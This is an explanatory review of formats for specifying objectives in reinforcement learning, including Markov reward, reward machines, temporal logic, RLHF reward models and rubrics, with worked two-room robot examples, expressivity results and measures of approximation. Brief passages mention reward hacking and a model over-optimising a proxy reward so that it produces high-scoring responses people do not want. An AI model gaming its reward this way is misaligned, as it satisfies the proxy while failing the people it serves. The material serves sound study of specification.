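# How well one format for human preferences can stand in for another, and what the wrong format costs

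## Formats for telling a machine what people want

An AI system that chooses its own actions needs some statement of what counts as choosing well. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, that statement is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system does. Engineers can also list several objectives, write a formula in temporal logic, fit a scoring function to people's judgements, or give a grader a checklist. Each of these is a specification format, a language for stating an objective. Some formats can express preferences that others cannot, and people often use a convenient format in place of one that fits.

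Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch coffee from the kitchen, bring it to the study, and not break the vase in the hall. A reward could give 10 points for a delivery and minus 50 for a broken vase. A temporal-logic formula would set a condition on everything the robot ever does: at some point it has coffee, at some later point it is in the study, and the vase never breaks. The owner could also compare recordings of the robot in pairs and pick the better one each time, or write "The coffee arrives. Nothing breaks." These versions are not quite equivalent. Under the reward, five deliveries make up for one broken vase. The formula never allows the vase to break, but it treats coffee delivered in two minutes the same as coffee delivered in two weeks.

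### A house with two rooms

A simplified version of the house has only a kitchen and a study. At each step the robot either stays where it is or moves to the other room, and moving always works. It starts in the kitchen, where it picks up a fresh cup on every visit. This fully specifies an environment, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a starting state, but not yet an objective. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is stationary if those probabilities don't depend on the past. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen formats in environments of this kind, with finitely many states and actions. It considers only stationary policies because common algorithms find them.

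A Markov reward is a number for each step that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. The robot could get 1 for arriving in the study with a fresh cup, 0.4 for each step it waits in the study, where it is on hand for other errands, and 0 for anything else. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by the discount factor to the power t. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards.

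With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that moves at every step collects rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. A robot that delivers one cup and then waits in the study gets 1 + 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6. A robot that never leaves the kitchen gets 0. The first policy is therefore the best of the three, and the last is the worst. Comparing every policy this way, including those that choose at random, gives a policy ordering, which is a ranking of all policies from best to worst, with ties allowed.

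If the discount factor is lowered to 0.5, shuttling earns 1/(1 − 0.25), about 1.33, while waiting earns 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. The top two policies swap places although no reward has changed, so the discount factor is part of what people want.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it makes each transition. At a discount factor of 0.9, the shuttling robot's counts are 5.26 for going from kitchen to study and 4.74 for going back. The waiting robot's counts are 1 for going to the study and 9 for staying there. Both sets of counts add up to 10. Multiplying each count by the reward for that transition and adding the results gives the earlier returns of 5.26 and 4.6. Because a Markov reward assigns a fixed number to each transition, two policies with the same occupancy measure get the same return under every Markov reward.

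### The other formats

Discounted Markov reward is the standard format, but how well it works depends heavily on what the state contains. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) includes a coffee task on a grid where the state is only the robot's position. Entering the office should earn a reward of 1 if the robot has already visited the coffee machine and 0 otherwise, so position alone does not determine the reward. The two-room house avoids this problem only because every trip to the study begins beside the coffee.

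A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that supplies the missing memory by tracking the relevant part of the history and setting the reward accordingly. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example close to the household wish, in which a robot must take coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the robot reaches the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward. Once the designer adds the machine's state to the robot's position, the reward is Markov again, though the robot has more states to learn about.

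Linear temporal logic builds formulas from facts about single steps and the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The coffee wish becomes "eventually (coffee and eventually study) and always (vase intact)". A formula is true or false of an entire infinite run, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true of its run. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the logic as declarative, because it states what should happen, and reward machines as procedural, because they specify step by step how the agent earns its reward.

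A specification with several objectives gives each concern its own reward and includes a rule for ranking the resulting lists of returns. The rule might be a weighted sum, or might put the vase first and use deliveries only to break ties. A constrained specification maximizes one reward and caps the rest, for example by asking for as many deliveries as possible while keeping expected breakages below some limit. Long-run average reward uses no discount factor and averages the reward per step over an endless run. In the two-room house, shuttling averages 0.5 and waiting averages 0.4, and nothing that happens in the first thousand steps affects either figure.

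With pairwise comparisons, a person only says which of two things is better and writes no specification. Written rules, used mostly for language models, are the newest of these formats in wide use. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, which is one general set of principles for all requests, from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular request. A grader, often another language model, scores each criterion, and the weighted sum of the scores is the reward.

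*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common version of the sum. The grader answers yes or no to each criterion, with positive weights for desirable properties and negative weights for undesirable ones. A response earns a criterion's weight, ignoring its sign, by having a desirable property or avoiding an undesirable one, and the reward is the fraction of the total weight it earns. For the robot, the weights might be 5 for delivering the coffee, 1 for announcing it and −4 for breaking the vase. A robot that does all three scores 6/10, while one that never moves scores 4/10 for leaving the vase intact. An owner who would rather go without coffee than lose the vase needs to give breaking it a weight below −6.

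### From comparisons to a trained policy

Comparisons do not tell a machine how good anything is, so developers need a model that connects choices to scores. Nearly all of them start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each option has a score r and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a simple picture of choice. The person perceives each option's score plus some random noise and picks whichever seems higher. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula follows exactly.

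Suppose the owner compares recordings A and B ten times and prefers A in eight of them. The best-fitting gap between their scores satisfies exp(gap) = 8/2, so the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If B then beats a third recording, C, in six comparisons out of ten, the gap between B and C is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Adding the two gaps gives 1.79 between A and C, which predicts an 86% chance that the owner prefers A to C, even though the owner never compared them. This prediction depends on the assumption that one score per recording accounts for every choice. The data determine only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to all three scores leaves every probability the same. Zeng and colleagues point out that the fit becomes unique once the score of one reference option is known.

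A language model can produce far too many responses for anyone to score them one by one. Developers therefore train a reward model, a function that scores outputs and that they fit to human feedback. In the design Lambert describes, they take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response together. For each pair of responses in the data, the training loss is

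−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point lower. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the gaps between scores to make people's recorded choices more likely.

The reward model then takes the place of a hand-written reward. Developers start with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. They draw a prompt, generate a response, score it, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each episode is one prompt and one response, so there is usually no discounting. Training maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from where they started. This penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising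 it too hard produces high-scoring responses that people don't want.

How strongly training favors higher-scoring responses depends on β. In Zeng and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a fixed reward r, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1.39, the higher-scoring one gets 80% of the probability at β = 1, the same share as in the owner's choices between A and B. It gets 94% at β = 0.5, and at β = 0.1 its odds exceed a million to one. A small β can therefore turn a modest majority among the people who gave feedback into near-certainty in the trained model.

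InstructGPT, OpenAI's model from just before ChatGPT, made this recipe standard. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The recipe is now one of several training stages, which also include imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

### What a goal looks like and what it means

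Adding 100 to every score in a specification leaves the preferences it expresses unchanged, so its meaning cannot lie in the numbers themselves. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes this precise by borrowing the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. An active sentence and its passive counterpart have different forms but describe the same event. Similarly, a reward of 7 means nothing alone. Rewards combine into values, values rank policies, and the preferences among policies are the meaning. Two utility functions that produce the same preferences therefore mean the same thing. The paper gives the example of a person who wants to eat out less. Wanting to cook at home more means nearly the same thing, but it makes it easier to start planning.

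The two-room house has such a rewording. It gives a reward of 2.8 for arriving with coffee, 0.2 for each step of waiting and −2 for leaving the study, and it keeps the discount factor at 0.9. Three of the four rewards are new, but shuttling is still worth 5.26, waiting 4.6 and idling 0. This method, called potential-based shaping, gives each state a number, its potential, and adds to every reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Here the study has potential 2 and the kitchen 0. The penalty for leaving is essential. Abel and Ho describe a marathon runner who sets a side goal of beating yesterday's time. Unless the runner also minds slipping back, the best plan is to keep getting slower and then faster again forever.

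Whether a specification's meaning should be a complete ordering of policies is debatable. It could instead be just a division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable, or the identity of the best one. Subramani and colleagues choose the complete ordering because training often stops short of the best policy, and a specification that ranks mediocre policies correctly still gives useful guidance. Under this definition, one specification captures another exactly when both rank all policies the same way.

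The choice of format still affects computation. Many planning and learning algorithms use dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Markov rewards suit this method, but according to Abel and Ho, strict priority orderings, such as "the vase first, then deliveries", do not support it. An engineer may therefore have good reason to replace a format that states the wish exactly with a less expressive one that existing algorithms can handle.

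### When one format stands in for another

Joar Skalse, then finishing a doctorate at Oxford, posed the general problem in February 2025 in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an outline of the field that starts from the choice of format. The default is discounted Markov reward. Skalse considers it probably a reasonable default, but worth re-examining from time to time because the approach to every other question depends on it. Researchers must assume some format for goals before they can ask how to measure the difference between two goals, or whether a learning method ends up with the right one. That assumption can be false, because no Markov reward can express some policy orderings. Skalse therefore asked when one format can approximate another that it cannot capture exactly, and what the consequences are of assuming the wrong one. Skalse's example was replacing several objectives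 with a single reward.

A poorer specification captures a richer one approximately if optimising the poorer one loses at most a stated amount, as measured by the richer one. This loss, called regret, is the best achievable value under the true objective minus the value achieved. Suppose the owner's true objective is the original two-room reward with a discount factor of 0.9, and an engineer writes "eventually coffee reaches the study" in temporal logic. Shuttling satisfies the formula with certainty, and so does delivering once and waiting, which has a regret of 0.66. But a robot that leaves the kitchen with a 1 in 100 chance at each step, and then waits in the study, also delivers with probability 1. Its value is about 0.42 and its regret is 4.84, out of a possible 5.26. The regret approaches 5.26 as the robot gets slower, so optimising this formula guarantees the owner almost nothing.

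An engineer who writes a reward formula chooses its format knowingly, but a system that learns from feedback takes its format from the assumptions of its learning method, since nobody can observe a reward function directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, assumes that people's answers reflect an underlying reward plus noise of the Bradley–Terry kind. A learner is misspecified when the truth lies outside the possibilities it allows for. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats some misspecification as unavoidable, because every such method rests on assumptions about ethics and human psychology that nobody should expect to get exactly right.

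## What a format can and cannot express exactly

Reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Richard Sutton named this the reward hypothesis in 2004. Abel, Dabney and colleagues made part of this hypothesis testable in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They fix an environment and a task, and ask whether any Markov reward in that environment captures the task exactly.

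### Three kinds of task

In this setting, a designer, Alice, knows what she wants, and a learner, Bob, sees only rewards. Alice can specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, or an ordering of trajectories, which are runs of a fixed number of steps. An ordering of trajectories suits wishes such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. A reward captures the task if the discounted returns from the starting state respect everything Alice specified. All the policies are deterministic, so each picks one action per state.

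An ordering can rank one failure above another. In a grid with a goal and a fire, a robot that never moves and one that walks into the fire both fail, but Alice cares a good deal about which one happens.

A reward function can capture a set of acceptable policies in a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, all the acceptable policies tie for the highest return. In the loose sense, their returns may differ, as long as each acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one.

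### Walking in a circle

In a version of the two-room house with a second door between the kitchen and the study, the robot changes rooms at every step and chooses only which door to use, front or back. The owner wants it to walk in a circle, leaving by one door and returning by the other, in either direction. Of the four deterministic policies, front-back and back-front are acceptable, while front-front and back-back are not. The task is an exclusive-or because the robot must choose each door in exactly one room.

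Let k₁ and k₂ be the rewards for leaving the kitchen by the front and back doors, and s₁ and s₂ the rewards for leaving the study by them. The robot leaves the kitchen at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the study at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. With discount factor γ, the returns are

front-back: (k₁ + γs₂) / (1 − γ²)

back-front: (k₂ + γs₁) / (1 − γ²)

front-front: (k₁ + γs₁) / (1 − γ²)

back-back: (k₂ + γs₂) / (1 − γ²)

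The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger, so no Markov reward captures the task, strictly or loosely, at any discount factor. Abel and colleagues show that changing the transition probabilities does not help either.

The best action in a state does not depend on how the robot got there. If using either door is optimal in each room, every combination of doors is optimal. When every policy visits every state, a reward can strictly capture an acceptable set of policies exactly when the set is defined by a list of allowed actions for each state, with all combinations permitted. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others captures such a set.

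In a blog post about the work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give a larger version, in which a robot should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position does not include that information.

If the owner of the two-door house forbids only back-back, loose capture is possible but strict capture is not. Strict capture requires the other three policies to tie, and the equal totals would then make back-back tie with them. A reward of 1 for each use of the front door achieves loose capture. At a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 10 for front-front, 5.26 for front-back, 4.74 for back-front and 0 for back-back.

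Some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward because they rank one policy above another that behaves identically. In the original one-door house, a robot that always stays in the kitchen never reaches the study, so no reward can favour "stay in the kitchen, but leave the study if you are ever there" over "stay wherever you are".

### Turning the test into a linear program

Larger cases require a computer. For a given occupancy measure, the return is linear in the rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another imposes a linear inequality on the unknown rewards. A linear program can then find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. For strict capture of an acceptable set, the procedure is as follows.

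1. List the fringe, which is every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return.
4. Require every fringe policy to fall short of that return by at least a margin ε.
5. Find the rewards, within some fixed range, that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, those rewards capture the task. If the best ε is 0, no Markov reward does.

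In the two-door house, the fringe consists of front-front and back-back. Step 4 requires front-front plus ε to be at most front-back, and back-back plus ε to be at most back-front. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the equal totals leaves 2ε ≤ 0, by the same argument as the hand proof.

Checking only the fringe saves a lot of work. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, but each has only 8 neighbours that differ from it in one state. Checking the fringe is enough because any suboptimal policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, with each change improving the policy. The optimal policy must be acceptable, because otherwise a path of improvements from an acceptable policy to the optimum would have to cross the fringe, where returns are lower. A path from any unacceptable policy to the optimum must therefore pass through the fringe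 before it reaches the acceptable set. This means the starting policy is no better than some fringe policy, and every acceptable policy beats that fringe policy.

For an ordering of policies or trajectories, the program has one constraint for each ranked pair. Abel and colleagues prove that all three versions run in time polynomial in the length of the task. But a complete ordering of the deterministic policies for 20 states and 3 actions has about 3.5 billion entries. The designer must also know the transition probabilities, and the rewards must be free to take any value. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, finding one that fits an ordering becomes NP-hard.

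### How many tasks pass

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by running the linear program on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set, and how much its policies differed.

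The expressible share was below 100% in nearly every condition, so inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Loose capture succeeded clearly more often than strict capture. The share fell as the sets grew, and fell most strikingly as the policies in a set became less alike, though these trends may be specific to these small environments. The rule for strict capture explains why similarity matters. If two policies differ in several states, their mixtures tie with them for best. So where every policy visits every state, a pair can be strictly captured only if the two policies differ in a single state. With four states and three actions, 8 of the 80 possible partners for any policy meet this condition, or one pair in ten.

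An agent can also learn from the rewards that the linear program produces. In one test, an agent moved around a small grid with a fire, and its moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. Two very cautious policies counted as acceptable. Using the program's rewards, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

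### One task, two houses

Designers often do not know exactly where a robot will work, so they may need one reward that expresses the task in several environments. Combining the inequalities from those environments gives a single linear program, which finds such a reward if one exists. Sometimes none does, even though the task can be expressed in each environment separately.

An example from Abel and colleagues can be pictured as a robot that starts at random in room A or room B and has two buttons to press. In one house, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 sends it to the other room. In a second house, the buttons are swapped. The task is to press button 1 in room A and button 2 in room B. In the first house, a robot that does this ends up in A and stays there, so a reward for being in A works. In the second house it ends up in B, so the reward has to be for being in B. No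 single reward that depends only on the room works in both houses.

The proof works only because the reward depends on the room alone. A reward that also depended on the button could be higher for the right button in each room and would work in both houses. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures exist for rewards of this kind, but do not prove it.

### A map of seventeen formats

Subramani and colleagues extend the test from single tasks to whole formats. One format is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. The specification may change from one environment to the next, so the comparison does not address the problem of the two houses. The paper covers seventeen formats and determines whether the first is at least as expressive as the second for all 289 ordered pairs, including each format paired with itself.

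Much of what a format can express depends on whether it applies a formula before or after averaging over chance. For example, an owner might want at least a 50% chance that coffee arrives but not care how much higher it is. A formula applied after averaging can easily express this preference, but a score given to each run before averaging cannot. If successful runs score higher, a 90% chance of success always has a higher average score than a 50% chance.

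Three groups of formats turn out to be equally expressive:

- Formats that apply before averaging. These are arbitrary scores for whole runs, arbitrary functions of one discounted return, and arbitrary functions of several discounted returns.
- Formats that apply after averaging. These are arbitrary functions of several expected returns, of the occupancy measure, or of the probabilities of runs.
- Formats that replace the function in the second group with an arbitrary ranking, which allows strict priorities.

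Many other pairs have no winner, because each format can express something that the other cannot.

| Wish | Can express it | Cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment | Markov reward, long-run average reward | Temporal logic |
| Care about what happens only early on | Markov reward, temporal logic | Long-run average reward |
| Let a tiny change in policy cause a jump in value | Temporal logic, long-run average reward | Markov reward, reward machines |
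| Reach a threshold probability and then stop caring | A function of one expected return | Scores for whole runs |
| Put one expected return strictly before another | A ranking of lists of returns | Any single number per policy |
| Care about behaviour in states the policy never visits | An arbitrary number per policy | A ranking of lists of returns |

The one-door house illustrates the first two rows. Shuttling, waiting and idling each produce one run with certainty, so a temporal-logic formula scores each 0 or 1, and at least two must tie. Long-run average reward cannot distinguish leaving the kitchen at once from leaving it later, because waiting in the study scores 0.4 either way.

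Temporal logic, long-run average reward, reward machines, functions of one expected return, and regularised reward can each express a policy ordering that none of the other four can. Regularised reward subtracts a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, much like the penalty in language-model training. Ordinary Markov reward is less expressive than several of these formats, and Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that it cannot express some multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks. Switching to the most expressive formats may not help a designer, because Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them efficiently in general.

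Some of the equivalences rest on technicalities. For example, a function of one return is as expressive as arbitrary scores for runs, but only if any function at all is allowed. In the one-door house, the rewards could be 1 for staying in the kitchen, 2 for going to the study, 3 for staying there and 4 for going back, with a discount factor of 0.1. Shuttling between the rooms then has a return of 2.4242…, and going to the study and waiting there has a return of 2.3333…. The digits record the entire run, so a function of the return can give each run any value. Recording an endless run this way takes infinitely many digits, and real computers store only finitely many.

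Another technicality is that the number of objectives is unlimited. Matching every function of the occupancy measure can take one reward function for each transition (a state, action and next state), so an environment with four states and three actions can need 48.

The map also covers only stationary policies. Two policies with memory can have the same occupancy measure but produce different histories, and a reward machine can reward them differently. So once policies with memory are allowed, rankings of occupancy measures, near the top of the map, can no longer express everything that reward machines, near the bottom, can. Every negative result in the map still holds for policies with memory.

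### When Markov reward is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. It starts from a person's preferences over lotteries, which assign a probability to each finite history of observations and actions. Four of the five conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out preference cycles. Independence means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity means that if someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some lottery between the apple and chocolate is exactly as good to them as the banana.

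Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on histories whose expected value ranks the lotteries. A designer can then define the reward at each step as the change in utility. This change may depend on the whole history, so the reward need not be Markov.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the dependence on history. Take a transition t and a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. The person must be indifferent between two lotteries. One gives t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B. The other gives t followed by B with the same probability, and otherwise A. Written in utilities and multiplied by 1 + γ(t), this is

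u(t, then A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t, then B) + γ(t)u(A).

Let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is a Markov reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The same algebra runs backwards, so the five axioms hold exactly when a Markov reward of this kind represents the preferences.

The theorem lets the discount factor vary from one transition to the next, which the standard format does not. Subramani and colleagues assume a constant discount factor, so their negative results and this theorem apply to slightly different formats. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) has a closely related result. Its axiom of memorylessness requires that adding the same transition to the start of two prospects never change which is better, and this yields a reward and a positive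 multiplier for each transition.

The circle task breaks the fifth axiom. The robot should return by whichever door it did not leave by, so the preference between the two ways home reverses depending on how it left. The axiom allows the earlier step to shrink or erase that preference, but not to reverse it.

### Are inexpressible wishes irrational?

One argument is that if these axioms describe rational preference, a wish that no reward can express must be irrational, and a designer loses nothing by ignoring it. Subramani and colleagues take a version of this argument seriously. When only finitely many runs are possible, a ranking of lotteries must violate continuity or independence if scores for whole runs cannot express it. They therefore ask whether more expressive formats offer much benefit.

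The reply does not work for the fifth axiom. Wanting a robot to walk in a circle is reasonable, and it satisfies the other four axioms because we can score a run 1 if the robot alternates doors and 0 if it doesn't. The only problem is that the state doesn't include which door the robot last used, and a reward machine could add that memory. Bowling and colleagues likewise note that a richer state resolves the exclusive-or example. The four classic axioms justify scoring whole histories, which is a much weaker claim than the reward hypothesis for a given set of states.

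The independence axiom is harder to dismiss. Suppose an owner wants as many deliveries as possible but caps the chance of a broken vase at 10%. Plan A makes three deliveries with no risk of breakage, and plan B makes five with a 20% risk, so the owner chooses A. Now suppose the owner picks a plan, and the robot carries it out only if a coin lands heads and otherwise stays idle. Plan B then averages 2.5 deliveries with a 10% risk of breakage, while plan A averages 1.5 deliveries, so the owner switches to B. If the coin lands heads, the robot carries out a plan that the owner would have rejected without the coin. Bowling and colleagues consider this inconsistency much harder to defend than a simple violation of independence, because what the robot should do now depends on something that did not happen.

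The objection to the cap is reasonable for one robot and one vase, but the cap makes more sense for a thousand robots with a budget of 100 broken vases. If half the robots are idle, the other 500 can follow plan B and stay within budget, while all thousand could not. The idle robots are part of the fleet, so the right plan for the rest depends on how many are idle.

An owner who puts keeping the vase intact strictly before any number of coffee deliveries violates continuity, since no chance of breakage is small enough to accept. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that such preferences can still be expressed as a list of rewards in strict order of priority if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness. Few owners would hold to this order in practice, though, because the robot would never bring coffee if every trip past the vase carried some risk.

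Completeness also excludes preferences that leave some options uncompared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means encoding only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. Someone may have no view on how to trade justice against mercy, which is different from finding them equally good. A reward must still assign numbers to the options, which imposes a ranking or a tie that the person never chose.

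Psychologists have long documented people breaking these axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that goals are distinct from the behaviour of people who pursue them, and their theorem assumes that people can state goals rationally. That assumption is fair for a designer writing down a considered objective, but less fair for a system that has to infer the objective from people's choices. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms goals should satisfy.

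A wish can also fail the exact test without harming its owner. In the two-door house, the robot could receive a reward of 1 for leaving the kitchen by the front door and 1 for leaving the study by the back door. Front-back is then the only optimal policy, and a robot that finds it does everything the owner wants. The reward misleads the robot only if training stops early. At a discount factor of 0.9, front-back is worth 10, front-front 5.26, back-back 4.74, and back-front 0, even though the owner would have liked back-front as much as front-back.

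## How to measure an approximation between formats

Whether one format can approximate another depends on how approximation is defined, and reasonable definitions give very different answers. For example, no Markov reward can rank both ways of circling the two-door house above both ways of failing to circle it, yet a robot that fully optimises the right Markov reward still walks in a circle.

### Loss under the best policy

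Let J(π) be the value of policy π under the richer specification, which states the wish exactly. A poorer format captures J within e, in a given environment, if it contains some specification whose optimal policies π all satisfy

J(π) ≥ (best achievable J) − e.

We use the poorer specification only to select policies, and we measure the loss in J. In the two-door house, let J be 1 for the two circling policies and 0 for the other two. The reward from the end of the previous section makes front-back the only optimal policy. Front-back is a circling policy, so it has the highest possible J, and the reward captures J within 0.

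The definition uses "all" because policies can tie for optimal. For example, a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, and the owner can't know which one a learning algorithm will return.

e means little without a scale, because multiplying every value by 100 also multiplies the loss by 100. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the loss with the gap between the best and worst achievable values. In the one-door house, values run from 0 to 5.26. A robot that delivers once and then waits loses 0.66, or about 13% of that range.

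Loose capture, which Abel and colleagues call the "range" version of acceptable policies, was an early relaxation of this kind. It allows acceptable policies to fall up to some ε short of the highest return, but ε measures a difference in reward, not in how much the owner likes the policies. When the owner forbade only back-back, ε was 5.26, although the owner liked all three acceptable policies equally. The range version allows equally good policies to earn different returns, but no unacceptable policy may fall within that range, however slight its fault.

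### Paying a robot to follow the answer

In a known environment, approximate capture is nearly always possible through a trivial construction. For any deterministic policy, we can give a reward of 1 for the action it would take in the current state and 0 for any other action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chosen policy receives 1 at every step, for the maximum return of 10. A policy that ever acts differently in a state it reaches gets a lower return. Every optimal policy therefore behaves exactly like the chosen one, and if that one is best under J, the regret is 0. J can be a temporal-logic formula, a strict list of priorities, or anything else that depends only on behaviour.

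This compliance reward falls short when the best policy is not deterministic and stationary. For example, when the owner caps the risk of a broken vase at 10%, tossing a coin between the safe plan with three deliveries and the forbidden plan with five gives four deliveries on average at exactly the permitted risk. The expected return of the coin toss is the average of the two plans' returns, so any Markov reward that makes the toss optimal also makes the forbidden plan optimal. A reward that avoids this can at best select the plan with three deliveries, a loss of one delivery on average.

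Otherwise the compliance reward meets the definition perfectly, even though it is useless. People write rewards because they don't know the best policy, and writing this one requires knowing it already.

It also fails when the environment changes. Suppose the robot in the one-door house has two buttons, "stay" and "move", and a compliance reward is given for pressing "move". If someone swaps the buttons' wiring, a robot that presses "move" at every step still collects 10, but it stays in the kitchen forever and loses the full 5.26 by the owner's measure. The original reward, given when coffee arrives in the study, works with either wiring.

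### Tolerating imperfect optimisation

Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so a useful stand-in should also give good results when a policy is only close to optimal. Suppose we want the robot never to leave the kitchen, and the compliance reward gives 1 for each "stay". A robot that obeys forever has a return of 10. If it instead has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step, and otherwise presses "stay", its return is still more than 9.9999. Yet it is certain to leave eventually, so the probability that it satisfies the formula is 0.

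*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this concern by defining a robust translation. A translation is robust if, for every loss ε the owner will tolerate, there is some ε′ above 0 such that every policy within ε′ of optimal on the stand-in is within ε of optimal on the wish. In the kitchen example, for any ε below 1, no ε′ is small enough.

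They also prove that, in general, safety formulas, which require that something bad never happens, can't be robustly translated into discounted rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. Adding memory to the environment, as a reward machine does, doesn't help. A tiny change in the transition probabilities barely affects a discounted return, but it can change the probability of staying safe forever from 1 to 0.

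### Matching every value

A much stronger demand is that the stand-in give every policy nearly the right value. Write K(π) for the value of a policy under the poorer specification, and suppose that K(π) and J(π) differ by at most e for every π. Then optimising K loses at most 2e under J. Let p be optimal for K and q optimal for J. Then

J(p) ≥ K(p) − e ≥ K(q) − e ≥ J(q) − 2e.

The first and last steps hold because the values are close, and the middle step holds because p is optimal for K. If training stops at a policy δ short of optimal on K, the same argument gives a loss of at most 2e + δ, so matching values also guarantees tolerance.

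The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose J gives two policies values of 1 and 0, while K gives both 0.5. K is off by 0.5 on each policy, but an algorithm that maximizes K could pick the policy with value 0 under J and lose 1, which is twice the error.

For Markov rewards with the same discount factor γ, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bounds the loss by 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in reward on any single transition. Suppose an engineer in the one-door house sets the reward for waiting at 0.6 instead of the correct 0.4. The bound is 20 × 0.2 = 4. Under the wrong reward, waiting has a return of 6.4, more than shuttling's 5.26, so the robot waits and the owner loses 0.66, about a sixth of the bound.

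A small loss, however, does not imply similar values. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the value of shuttling from 5.26 to 52.6 without changing any preference.

Rescaling and shifting K before the comparison fixes that example, but the problem remains. In the two-door house, the returns of the two circling policies add up to the same total as the returns of the other two under any reward. Suppose some reward, after rescaling and shifting, came within e of J on all four policies. The circling policies' total would be at least 2 − 2e, and the other two policies' total would be at most 2e. Since the totals are equal, e would have to be at least 0.5. The 2e bound then allows a loss of 1, the largest possible, even though the right reward loses nothing.

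### Matching the ordering

The standard in the previous section was an exact match between policy orderings. Subramani and colleagues chose it partly because they know of no finer unit for comparing formats. But an ordering doesn't show how much better one policy is than another. Suppose J gives three policies values of 1, 0.01 and 0, and K gives them 1, 0.99 and 0. The orderings agree, but the second policy is within 1% of the best on K and loses 99% of the range on J.

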